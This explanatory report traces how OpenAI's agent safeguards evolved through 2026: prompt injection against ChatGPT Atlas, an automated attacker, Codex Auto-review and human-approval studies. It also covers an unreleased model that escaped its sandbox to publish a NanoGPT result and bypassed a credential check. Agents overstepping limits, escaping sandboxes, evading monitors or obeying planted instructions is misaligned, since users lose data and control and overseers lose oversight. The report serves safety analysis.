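When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it might revisit three restrictions: watch mode on sensitive sites, the ban on using ChatGPT's memory, and the limits on what the terminal could fetch from the internet. OpenAI appears never to have announced lifting any of them. Instead, it withdrew ChatGPT agent about a year later and set different rules for its successors.

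### How the restrictions ended

OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT agent have only two entries, one for the launch and one for the extension to Enterprise and education customers that August. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page still listed watch mode among the agent's safeguards. On 9 July, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, the company introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that works across a user's files and connected apps. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, subscribers complained that the old agent had vanished without explanation. OpenAI has since confirmed on its help page that ChatGPT agent is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer as Operator's did.

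OpenAI released the cloud browser in stages. At first it worked only on public websites, according to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. On 25 August OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers sign in to some websites through it, so that they could "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". In 2025 watch mode had required the user to stay, typically for a signed-in email or bank account. OpenAI's current help page describes no equivalent, and a task can continue after the user turns off their computer.

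Other checks now provide some of the same protection. By default, the cloud browser needs the user's approval before it visits a new site, though users can let a model approve addresses instead. When a site requires a password, a separate model looks for signs of phishing before the user sees the sign-in form. This improves on Operator's takeover mode, in which users had to spot fake login pages themselves. The agent is also supposed to request confirmation before payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse. But watch mode existed partly for cases where an agent fails to do so. Even GPT-5.5 missed some confirmations in OpenAI's tests, and there may be nobody watching when a cloud agent misses one.

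OpenAI added sign-ins to ChatGPT Work almost seven weeks after launching it. The company could have learned something about safety in that time, but it published no data from those weeks. The public evidence instead shows demand for sign-ins. Forum users objected that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but had to stop at the login page. Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI's documentation had ruled out sign-ins shortly before the company added them.

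OpenAI may still have been right to drop watch mode, because it could do little to keep users attentive. But the company said in 2025 that any change would depend on its other safeguards and on what it learned from deployment, and it has not published evidence about either.

The memory restriction lasted at least until October 2025, when, according to Futurism, OpenAI wrote that the agent in its new Atlas browser could not read or write ChatGPT memories. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that have their own memory and cloud computers and keep working between conversations. If a dot also reads email from strangers, it combines remembered personal details with exposure to planted instructions, a combination OpenAI avoided in 2025.

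Less is known about what happened to the terminal's network restriction. PPC Land (2026) reported that administrators can configure network access for ChatGPT Work's cloud environments, so organisations seem able to change a rule that was previously fixed. OpenAI does not appear to have explained what happened to the rule for individual subscribers.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a related change to its health feature. By default, ChatGPT no longer asked new users for permission each time it used their connected health data, though sensitive actions such as emailing the data still required approval. OpenAI did give a figure to explain this change, saying that more than 70 per cent of the feature's users had already chosen not to be asked each time. As with Codex's internet access, this is evidence of what users preferred rather than of safety.

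### Atlas and the user's own browser

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Operator and ChatGPT agent had worked in a remote browser, where users had to log in to each site specifically for the agent. Atlas's agent mode worked in the browser people used every day, where they might already be logged in to their email, bank and employer's systems. A successful prompt injection could therefore reach more of a user's accounts.

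*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) lists the limits OpenAI set in response. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use other programs on the computer. On certain sensitive sites, such as bank websites, it paused unless the user was watching. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, which kept the agent out of their accounts. This mode is a strong protection because a deceived agent cannot leak a user's emails without access to them, but it also rules out any task that needs an account.

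The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, published a longer explanation. He recommended logged-out mode for tasks that did not require an account, and otherwise advised people to give the agent narrow tasks on sites they trusted. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called logged-out mode "very smart" but thought it unfair to leave such security decisions to users. The security researcher mbgsec (2025), in a commentary with the same title, doubted that people would choose logged-out mode when the more useful option was right beside it.

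Willison also tried watch mode on GitHub and on a banking site. The agent kept working on both sites after he switched to another program. Stuckey had described a rule that paused the agent when the user left the browser tab, so switching programs may not have triggered the pause. If so, watch mode could work as designed even while the user was reading something else.

Within two days of the launch, several people had posted demonstrations of prompt injection against Atlas, including one that tampered with the user's clipboard, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI responded to Fortune's request for comment by pointing to Stuckey's statement. The demonstrations came from people looking for flaws and are not evidence that criminals had robbed anyone. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had found a flaw in Perplexity's Comet and warned that all AI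 browsers were vulnerable to such attacks. Some security experts said in Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) that the risks of AI browsers outweighed what the browsers could do at the time.

OpenAI already knew about the general weakness. It had carried out thousands of hours of red-teaming and warned at launch that its safeguards would not stop every attack. A release could also show which attacks people would actually try. Willison thought this was a real advantage. OpenAI can look for new attack patterns across all its users, so a successful attack should not work for long, although the discovery comes too late to protect the first victims.

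He was more sceptical of the safeguards, arguing that in security "99% is a failing grade". If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks and someone plants an instruction where 1,000 agents will read it, about ten will still follow it. The attacker can also keep changing the instruction until it works, whereas errors in an ordinary product do not adapt.

### An automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to find prompt injection attacks before outsiders do: using reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

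1. The attacking model proposes an instruction to plant in material the agent will read.
2. A simulator runs the agent on that material and returns a record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise its attempt, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
4. The attacking model learns from whether its attacks succeed, so it gets better at finding them.
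5. OpenAI trains the browser agent to ignore the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve its monitors and other safeguards.

OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders in the second step because it does not show the public the agent's full reasoning. An outside tester of Atlas might see only that an attack failed, while OpenAI's model also receives the reasoning, which can show how close the attack came to succeeding.

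The attacking model found ways to make the agent carry out harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in human red-teaming or external reports. In one test, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. After the attacking model found a new class of attacks, OpenAI retrained the agent, strengthened the safeguards around it, and delivered the update to all Atlas users.

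This fix was fast and useful, but OpenAI found the attacks in its own simulations, so it was not an example of learning from deployment. OpenAI could have done the same work before releasing Atlas. It wrote that it could also use real attackers' techniques in the process, but gave no example of doing so. It also did not publish the agent's failure rate before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the retraining helped, or whether it helped against attacks unlike those the attacking model tends to find.

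OpenAI did not expect the process to eliminate prompt injection. It compared the problem to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it hoped to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Earlier that month, according to Tech Digest, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also warned that prompt injection might never be fully mitigated and advised organisations to concentrate on reducing its impact.

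According to a 2026 lecture at UT Austin, prompt injection is hard to fix because a language model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same context, as the same kind of tokens (the small pieces of text it processes). Training can teach the model to give more weight to the user, but an attacker can look for cases where this learned tendency fails.

### Limiting the damage

In early 2026 OpenAI published several defences that should work even when an attacker has fooled the agent. The first deals with attackers hiding stolen data in the address of a page the agent opens, which lets the site's owner read the data. The same weakness had made it risky to let Codex fetch web pages.

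OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard against agents leaking private data through the web addresses they open. A separate program builds an index of public web addresses, much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. If the exact address the agent is about to open is in the index, it probably contains no private data, and the agent can open it. If not, the agent must look for another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites because such sites can redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people might click through them without thinking.

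This check does not have to detect an attack, so a new way of deceiving the agent does not automatically defeat it. But OpenAI claims only that it prevents data from leaking quietly through a web address. Other safeguards would have to stop a deceived agent from typing the same data into a form or putting it in an email.

In February OpenAI added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security staff. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in this mode ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no requests outside OpenAI's network. Lockdown Mode also disables features for which OpenAI could not give a strong guarantee of protection, including agent mode. OpenAI first offered the setting only to organisations such as businesses and schools, then extended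 it to personal accounts in June.

For everyone else, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels on some features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, including Codex's internet access. It acknowledged that the industry had not yet fully addressed the risks of these features, and promised to remove each label once security had improved enough. As with the launch restrictions of 2025, it did not say how it would measure that improvement.

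OpenAI explained the reasoning behind these changes in March in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). It reports that the most effective real attacks had come to resemble social engineering, in which a person tricks someone into helping, for example by posing as a colleague. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. The high recall that OpenAI reported for Operator's injection monitor is therefore weak evidence that it would catch attacks written to look like ordinary business email.

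OpenAI compared an agent to an employee who handles customer complaints and can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employee will sometimes believe them, so a sensible company limits how much any one employee can refund. For an AI agent, OpenAI recommends looking for a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. In the earlier restaurant search example, the source is the malicious comment and the sink is the agent's ability to send a password reset code to another site. Nobody can remove every malicious comment from the web, but OpenAI can block the transfer or show the user what the agent is about to send.

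Showing the user the data is better than making a general request for approval because it gives them something specific to check, but it still relies on their judgment.

### Newer models and the evidence from use

OpenAI's models have also become more resistant to prompt injection. In tests published in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's later automated attacker, according to TechRepublic. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the model's instructions. Indirect attacks, which rely on planted instructions, are the main danger for browser agents. They succeeded far more often, at rates of 3.77 per cent against Sol, 3.32 per cent against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna, which OpenAI chose as the default for free users of ChatGPT, was therefore more resistant to indirect attacks than the version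 for paying customers.

A failure rate of 3.77 per cent is low for a single attempt, but repeated attempts raise the risk. If attempts were independent, 20 different attacks would have about a 54 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9623^20). Real attempts are not independent. The tests also do not measure the chance of a breach in a finished product, where an attack that fools the model may still fail to get data out.

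In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also the model behind dots, so OpenAI introduced this greater resistance at the same time as agents that work for longer and with less supervision.

Evidence of what happened outside the tests is much harder to find. Atlas produced 20.3 per cent of measured web traffic from AI agents in May 2026, according to data from the security company HUMAN Security cited by PPC Land, so it had plenty of exposure to possible attacks. OpenAI wrote in its March article that the attacks it saw against ChatGPT mostly tried to extract private information from a conversation, and that most of those that it knew of failed because the model refused. But it did not publish how many attacks it had seen, how many had succeeded or whether any users had lost data. The example it printed came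 from security researchers.

The strongest evidence that deployment improved OpenAI's defences is the company's own statement that experience with real attacks led it to treat prompt injection as a form of social engineering and to concentrate on containing the damage. If so, deployment changed what the safeguards were supposed to do, which goes well beyond patching a single attack. However, the National Cyber Security Centre had given much the same advice three months earlier, and analysing software by its sources and sinks is an established security technique. OpenAI could probably have designed for containment from the start, and the limits on ChatGPT agent's terminal show that it had already begun to.

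When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would retire Atlas, it thanked the browser's users for teaching it how agents could help people browse and work online, according to MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists the resulting improvements, including multiple tabs, file downloads, better navigation and support for logging in, but the list contains no safeguards. As a safety measure, OpenAI had barred the Atlas agent from downloading files. The agent's replacement in the ChatGPT desktop app can download them, and a separate feature lets ChatGPT operate other programs on the user's computer. OpenAI has begun to supervise this wider access with a second model, which reviews significant actions involving connected tools before the agent carries them out.

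## User approvals in Codex and their replacement by a reviewing model

In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, a Codex setting in which a separate model, instead of the user, decides whether the agent may go beyond its sandbox. OpenAI said it made the change partly because of how its own staff had responded to approval requests.

### How approval requests backfired

Until then, Codex users had two main choices: full access, or the default settings, under which Codex often had to stop and ask permission for ordinary actions such as fetching a web page or running a short script. OpenAI's account of the change, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), describes three ways in which frequent requests made people less safe. Some users switched to full access. Others kept the sandbox but wrote rules that let whole classes of command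 bypass it. Others approved commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lacked the expertise, were tired of being asked, or both.

The permission rules are the least obvious of these problems. Codex lets users approve in advance all commands that begin with certain words. A rule for "cargo test", which runs a project's tests, avoids many interruptions at fairly little risk. But OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so these commands can delete files, read passwords or send data to a stranger. This rule gives the agent close to full access, although the settings still show a sandbox. OpenAI also found a rule that always let Codex start another copy of itself with the sandbox and approvals switched off.

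Users who read every request can also be misled, because the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not give the user enough information.

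OpenAI's finding counts as learning from deployment because staff were using Codex for their own work and the company changed a safeguard in response. OpenAI could have predicted part of the problem from earlier research, though the "python" rules would have been harder to foresee. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises research going back to 2010, which found that few people read or understand permission screens when installing software and that people tend to accept familiar-looking consent dialogs.

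OpenAI did not say how many users a "sizable minority" was, or whether any of these habits had led to harm. It also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, because interruptions made long unattended sessions almost impossible. The change would have been attractive to OpenAI even if the safety evidence had been weaker, though that does not make the finding wrong.

### How Auto-review works

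A user might ask Codex to fix a failing test, and Codex might need to download a package to do it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Auto-review* describes what happens next.

1. Codex starts work inside its sandbox.
2. The download would cross the sandbox boundary, so Codex requests permission for that exact action.
3. The request goes to the reviewer, a second Codex agent. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results. It does not receive the first agent's private reasoning.
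4. The reviewer weighs the request against the user's intent, the environment, the likely effect and a written security policy. It approves or denies the request and gives a reason.
5. If it approves, the download goes ahead. If it denies the request, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It must find a materially safer way or ask the user.

The policy is meant to stop the agent from sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, or doing irreversible damage. The reviewer can allow a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. In this example, it would probably approve installing a well-known package that the test needs and deny a command that also uploaded the project's passwords.

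In the published code, the agent stops after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again.

Auto-review leaves the sandbox as it is and changes only who answers Codex's approval requests. It therefore never examines what Codex does inside the sandbox. Requests to operate another application on the user's computer still go to the user.

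OpenAI used a separate model as the reviewer because the main agent is optimised to complete tasks and can therefore treat an approval rule as an obstacle. A reviewer with a narrower job is under less of that pressure, and OpenAI can test it separately. But the first reviewer was also an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, so it may have shared some blind spots with the agents it checked.

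Anthropic, which makes the competing agent Claude Code, gives its reviewer less information. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and instructions planted in a web page do not reach it. Codex's reviewer also sees the explanations and tool results, so it can check, for instance, where the agent found the name of a file it is trying to delete, but it is more exposed to persuasion and prompt injection. When Anthropic tried including this material, its reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent that is trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised.

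*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for offering users either a stream of permission requests or a reviewing model they may have little or no control over. This criticism applies less to Codex, because OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy, and users and companies can edit it.

### From 10,000 actions to 720,000 requests

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review across 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. At ten seconds a request, a person would spend two hours on 720 requests and half a minute on three.

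The snapshot measures convenience, not whether the seven denied actions were dangerous or the 713 approved ones were safe. OpenAI also reported that the reviewer accepted 99.1 per cent of the requests that users had approved in a sample of real sessions. This is good evidence that the reviewer seldom blocks work people want done. But some of those users may have approved requests they did not understand, and the reviewer may have been wrong to agree with them.

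OpenAI measured safety on partly artificial data because its own traffic contained too few dangerous requests. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions, a category that covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the remaining types of prompt injection were included, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, it denied 90.2 per cent. OpenAI said the reviewer had mostly allowed the missed cases because it did not consider them serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed.

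A recall of 90.3 per cent can still let many dangerous actions through. Suppose Codex makes 720,000 requests, a thousand times as many as in the snapshot, and one in 1,000 is dangerous in the overeager way. Of those 720 dangerous requests, the reviewer would deny about 650 and approve about 70. Suppose it also denies 0.9 per cent of the harmless requests, the rate at which it rejected requests that users had approved. It would wrongly deny about 6,500 requests, and only about 9 per cent of its denials would be correct.

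Low precision did more harm in Operator, where every false alarm stopped the user, than it does in Codex, which deals with most denials itself. The 70 missed actions are the bigger problem, and they would be hard to find because 99.99 per cent of the reviewer's approvals would be correct. The number of missed actions depends on how common dangerous requests are, which OpenAI has not published. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would miss about seven.

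Real overeager actions may be harder to catch than artificial ones. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases, probably nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If Auto-review missed 17 per cent of dangerous requests, about 122 of the 720 would pass instead of 70.

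Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for an outside test of how Auto-review handles prompt injection. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. The attacks succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19.03 per cent in full access mode. The success rate was therefore about 70 per cent lower with Auto-review, although some of the difference is due to the sandbox, which full access removes. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode.

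These results are compatible with OpenAI's 99.3 per cent because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI counted how many dangerous requests its reviewer denied, whereas Trajectory Labs counted successful attacks, some of which may have involved no request to the reviewer. Trajectory Labs also tested without the protections in OpenAI's browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

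### Would users have caught more?

Auto-review replaces a person, so its errors should be compared with a person's. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This rate is weak evidence that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and Auto-review itself approves about 99 per cent of requests.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it, while Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after they had seen 50 or more requests.

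The testers were not working on their own projects, and people probably do better when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also used the study to justify making auto mode the default. But low stakes cannot easily explain why testers did worse as a session went on, because the stakes did not change. The decline looks more like the approval fatigue that OpenAI described.

Anthropic found the same overbroad rules among users of Claude Code, so OpenAI's staff were not unusual. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reported that 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for programs such as Python that allowed nearly as much.

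Claude Code ignores these broad rules in auto mode, so the commands still go to the reviewer. OpenAI advises Codex users to write narrower rules and warns that broad ones often remove the boundary Auto-review is meant to guard, but its documentation does not mention Codex ignoring them automatically. If Codex does follow them, an old "python" rule could let the riskiest commands skip Auto-review even after a user turns it on.

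Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, the share was 61 per cent, not reliably lower than the 67 per cent among the rest. This is a problem for Codex's original design, which relied on users to review the finished code, because a command that reads a password or clears a database may leave no trace in that code.

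Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These self-reports from volunteers do not show what caused the habit, but they give little reason to expect warnings alone to fix it.

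Human approval worked better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven actions, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment.

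The approval requests in Yan's study were easier to judge. There were only 18, and each described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People still approved about 40 per cent of the actions nobody had asked for. Some of these were mild actions that a real user might have welcomed, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.

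In another version of the study, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, so seeing fewer requests did not make them noticeably more careful. Fatigue probably matters less over 18 requests than over hundreds.

The content of a request seems to affect how closely people look at it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a plan or a diff. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. Wu and colleagues also found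 that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several dangerous types of action without close review.

People tend to stop checking a system that usually works, which is called automation complacency. Research has found that they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as many developers are when they use Codex. According to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of a study by Anthropic, new Claude Code users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That works only while they are watching, and Auto-review is meant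 for long tasks that often run unattended.

### OpenAI's caveats and its controls on staff

OpenAI warned that Auto-review did not guarantee security. The company's testers had misled the reviewing model into approving commands it should have stopped. OpenAI was fixing these cases but did not expect this kind of system ever to provide the certainty of a fixed rule.

Trębacz and colleagues also wrote that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. OpenAI therefore also uses other methods, including monitoring whole trajectories. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had changed a review check for its coding agents after two internal tasks exposed ways to disrupt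 monitoring.

OpenAI's staff could not override the company-wide Codex settings it published in May 2026, which included a ban on full access. Together with Auto-review, these settings addressed much of the behaviour that OpenAI had reported the month before. The company also wrote narrow rules for common commands. One allowed staff's agents to view and list pull requests without approval, but did not cover changing them.

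The network settings allowed Codex to reach expected sites, blocked others and required approval for unfamiliar ones. Its web searches could use only OpenAI's stored copies of pages. These limits meant that a mistaken approval by the reviewer could do less damage than on the computer of a customer who had set no limits.

OpenAI also began logging users' requests, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. When security software flagged unusual behaviour by Codex, another AI agent used the logs to work out what the user had asked for and what Codex had done. It passed its analysis to the security team, who decided whether the behaviour was expected, an honest mistake or something worse. OpenAI could also see from the logs how often the sandbox blocked or interrupted work, and which settings needed adjusting.

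OpenAI could use these logs to answer several questions that the April account left open, such as how often Auto-review approved something it should have denied and whether staff had fewer accidents after the change, but it has not published those results. It reported that most Codex desktop use within the company, measured by the amount of text processed, had moved to Auto-review by the end of April, and that this increased its confidence in offering the setting more widely. This adoption is better evidence that Auto-review is convenient than that it is safe, because a reviewer that approved everything would also be popular.

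### Confirmation for rare, irreversible actions

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A reviewing model that misses one dangerous request in ten may be good enough for actions a user can undo, but not for deleting a company's only copy of its customer records, so there is still a case for asking a person before actions like that.

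Simply adding a person after the reviewing model would achieve little. In Anthropic's experiment, the model allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers who saw those commands rejected only six. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers noticed a smaller share of the dangers that the model missed than of those it caught. Human confirmation is therefore useful only if people pay more attention to it than the testers paid to those requests.

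One way to get users to consider approval requests more carefully is to send fewer of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. Someone who gets five requests can read each one, but by the three-hundredth harmless request, the user has got into the habit of clicking "approve" and may let a malicious action through. The example is hypothetical, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured. Because Auto-review sent only three of 10,000 actions to the user, OpenAI could add a few confirmations for irreversible actions without burdening users as much as before.

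An approval request must also include the information users need to decide. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend making clearer what an action will do and whether the user can reverse it. "This will permanently delete 40,000 customer records" is much easier to judge than the command that would do it. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may have approved out of fatigue.

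Users can also say what they meant, which the reviewing model can only infer. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its early tests came from misreading what the user had consented to. If a user asks an agent to delete a project's old branches, only the user knows whether that includes branches shared with colleagues, and asking them would settle it.

Fixed rules should decide when Codex asks the user for approval. If the reviewer chooses which actions to refer, the user will never be asked about the dangerous ones it misses. According to OpenAI's May account, Auto-review can approve even high-risk actions when it finds sufficient authorisation from the user, so a misunderstanding like the one that led Operator to buy eggs could still end in an irreversible action. A rule that always requires the user's approval before Codex deletes a live database would not depend on the reviewer's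 judgement. ChatGPT Wallet already has a similar rule, which requires a biometric check for every purchase.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although its own data generally support automatic review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when the work affects other teams.

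The main difficulty is identifying irreversible actions in advance. If a list of them is too broad, the constant approval requests return, and if it relies on the wording of commands, it can miss a deletion hidden in a script. Users can also approve a mistake that neither they nor the agent has noticed. A user shown the command with which GPT-5.6 mistakenly deleted home folders in July 2026 might well have approved it. Backups, or a sandbox that blocked the agent from the home folder, would have protected the user's files even if the user had approved the command.

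## Unreleased models in 2026: failures in staff use and the pauses that followed

Auto-review considers requests one at a time, and only when an agent asks to leave its sandbox. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff an unreleased model that sometimes tried to leave without asking. No customers were using the model, but the account OpenAI published on 20 July is the most complete public example of the company's method, because it describes both what went wrong and what OpenAI changed in response.

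### The NanoGPT upload

OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The persistence that helps with such problems also gives a model more chances to do something unwanted. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out.

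An unreleased OpenAI model got around its sandbox during an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results as a public pull request on GitHub. The model discovered a better way to adjust the training process and then followed the contest's instructions instead of OpenAI's. The sandbox blocked outside access, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the result.

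Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step because they could not get past the sandbox. They may have made the same mistake about which instruction to follow, but if so, it had no visible effect. They would all have passed a test that recorded only whether anything reached GitHub, so that test would have given OpenAI no warning of what a more persistent model might do.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, the first with 3,030 training steps and the last with 2,890. One came from another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the pull request while the company Prime Intellect was evaluating the model on the contest.

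The harm was slight because only a useful training technique leaked. But a customer's data or OpenAI's own source code would have been just as hard to recall. Letting only a few people set a model tasks does not limit where the results go if the model can get out of its sandbox.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

In another case, the model got around a check meant to stop it from using a credential, and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that safeguards that judge actions individually can miss a forbidden result when each step towards it looks acceptable.

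An agent might copy a customer list into its working folder, rename the file, and an hour later upload the folder to a site the project regularly uses. A reviewer who sees only the upload might approve it without knowing that the folder contains customers' details, which would be clear from the whole trajectory (the full sequence of steps).

Long tasks also make rare mistakes likely. If a model had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, a task of 50 steps would have about a 5 per cent chance of including one. For a task of 5,000 steps, the chance would be more than 99 per cent. The risk could be higher if the model keeps trying after being blocked, because it can learn from each blocked attempt what the safeguard detects.

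OpenAI paused staff access and made four changes, one of which was to turn the failures it had seen into new tests that better matched the length and kind of work staff gave the model. The company reported that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This would be important because tests based on past failures can be poor predictors of ordinary behaviour, but OpenAI gave no figures to support the claim.

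The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to retain them. This should help with restrictions such as "post only to Slack", which a user may give at the start and the model may still need to follow hours later.

The other two changes concerned supervision. A new monitor checks a session as it runs for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. Unlike Auto-review, it does not wait for the agent to request permission. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the agent had done in a long session and when the monitor had intervened. Without a readable record, someone who returns to a paused session after several hours would have little basis for deciding. Even with a record, the user must judge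 a long series of actions, and Anthropic's testers had usually failed to notice a single dangerous command.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of work environments in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that they caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the misses were low-severity. It did not publish the number of cases, the number of false alarms or the share of bad actions caught, so the result cannot be compared with the recall figures for Operator and Auto-review. The model's behaviour also varies between runs, so some misbehaviour may have disappeared from the replay by chance.

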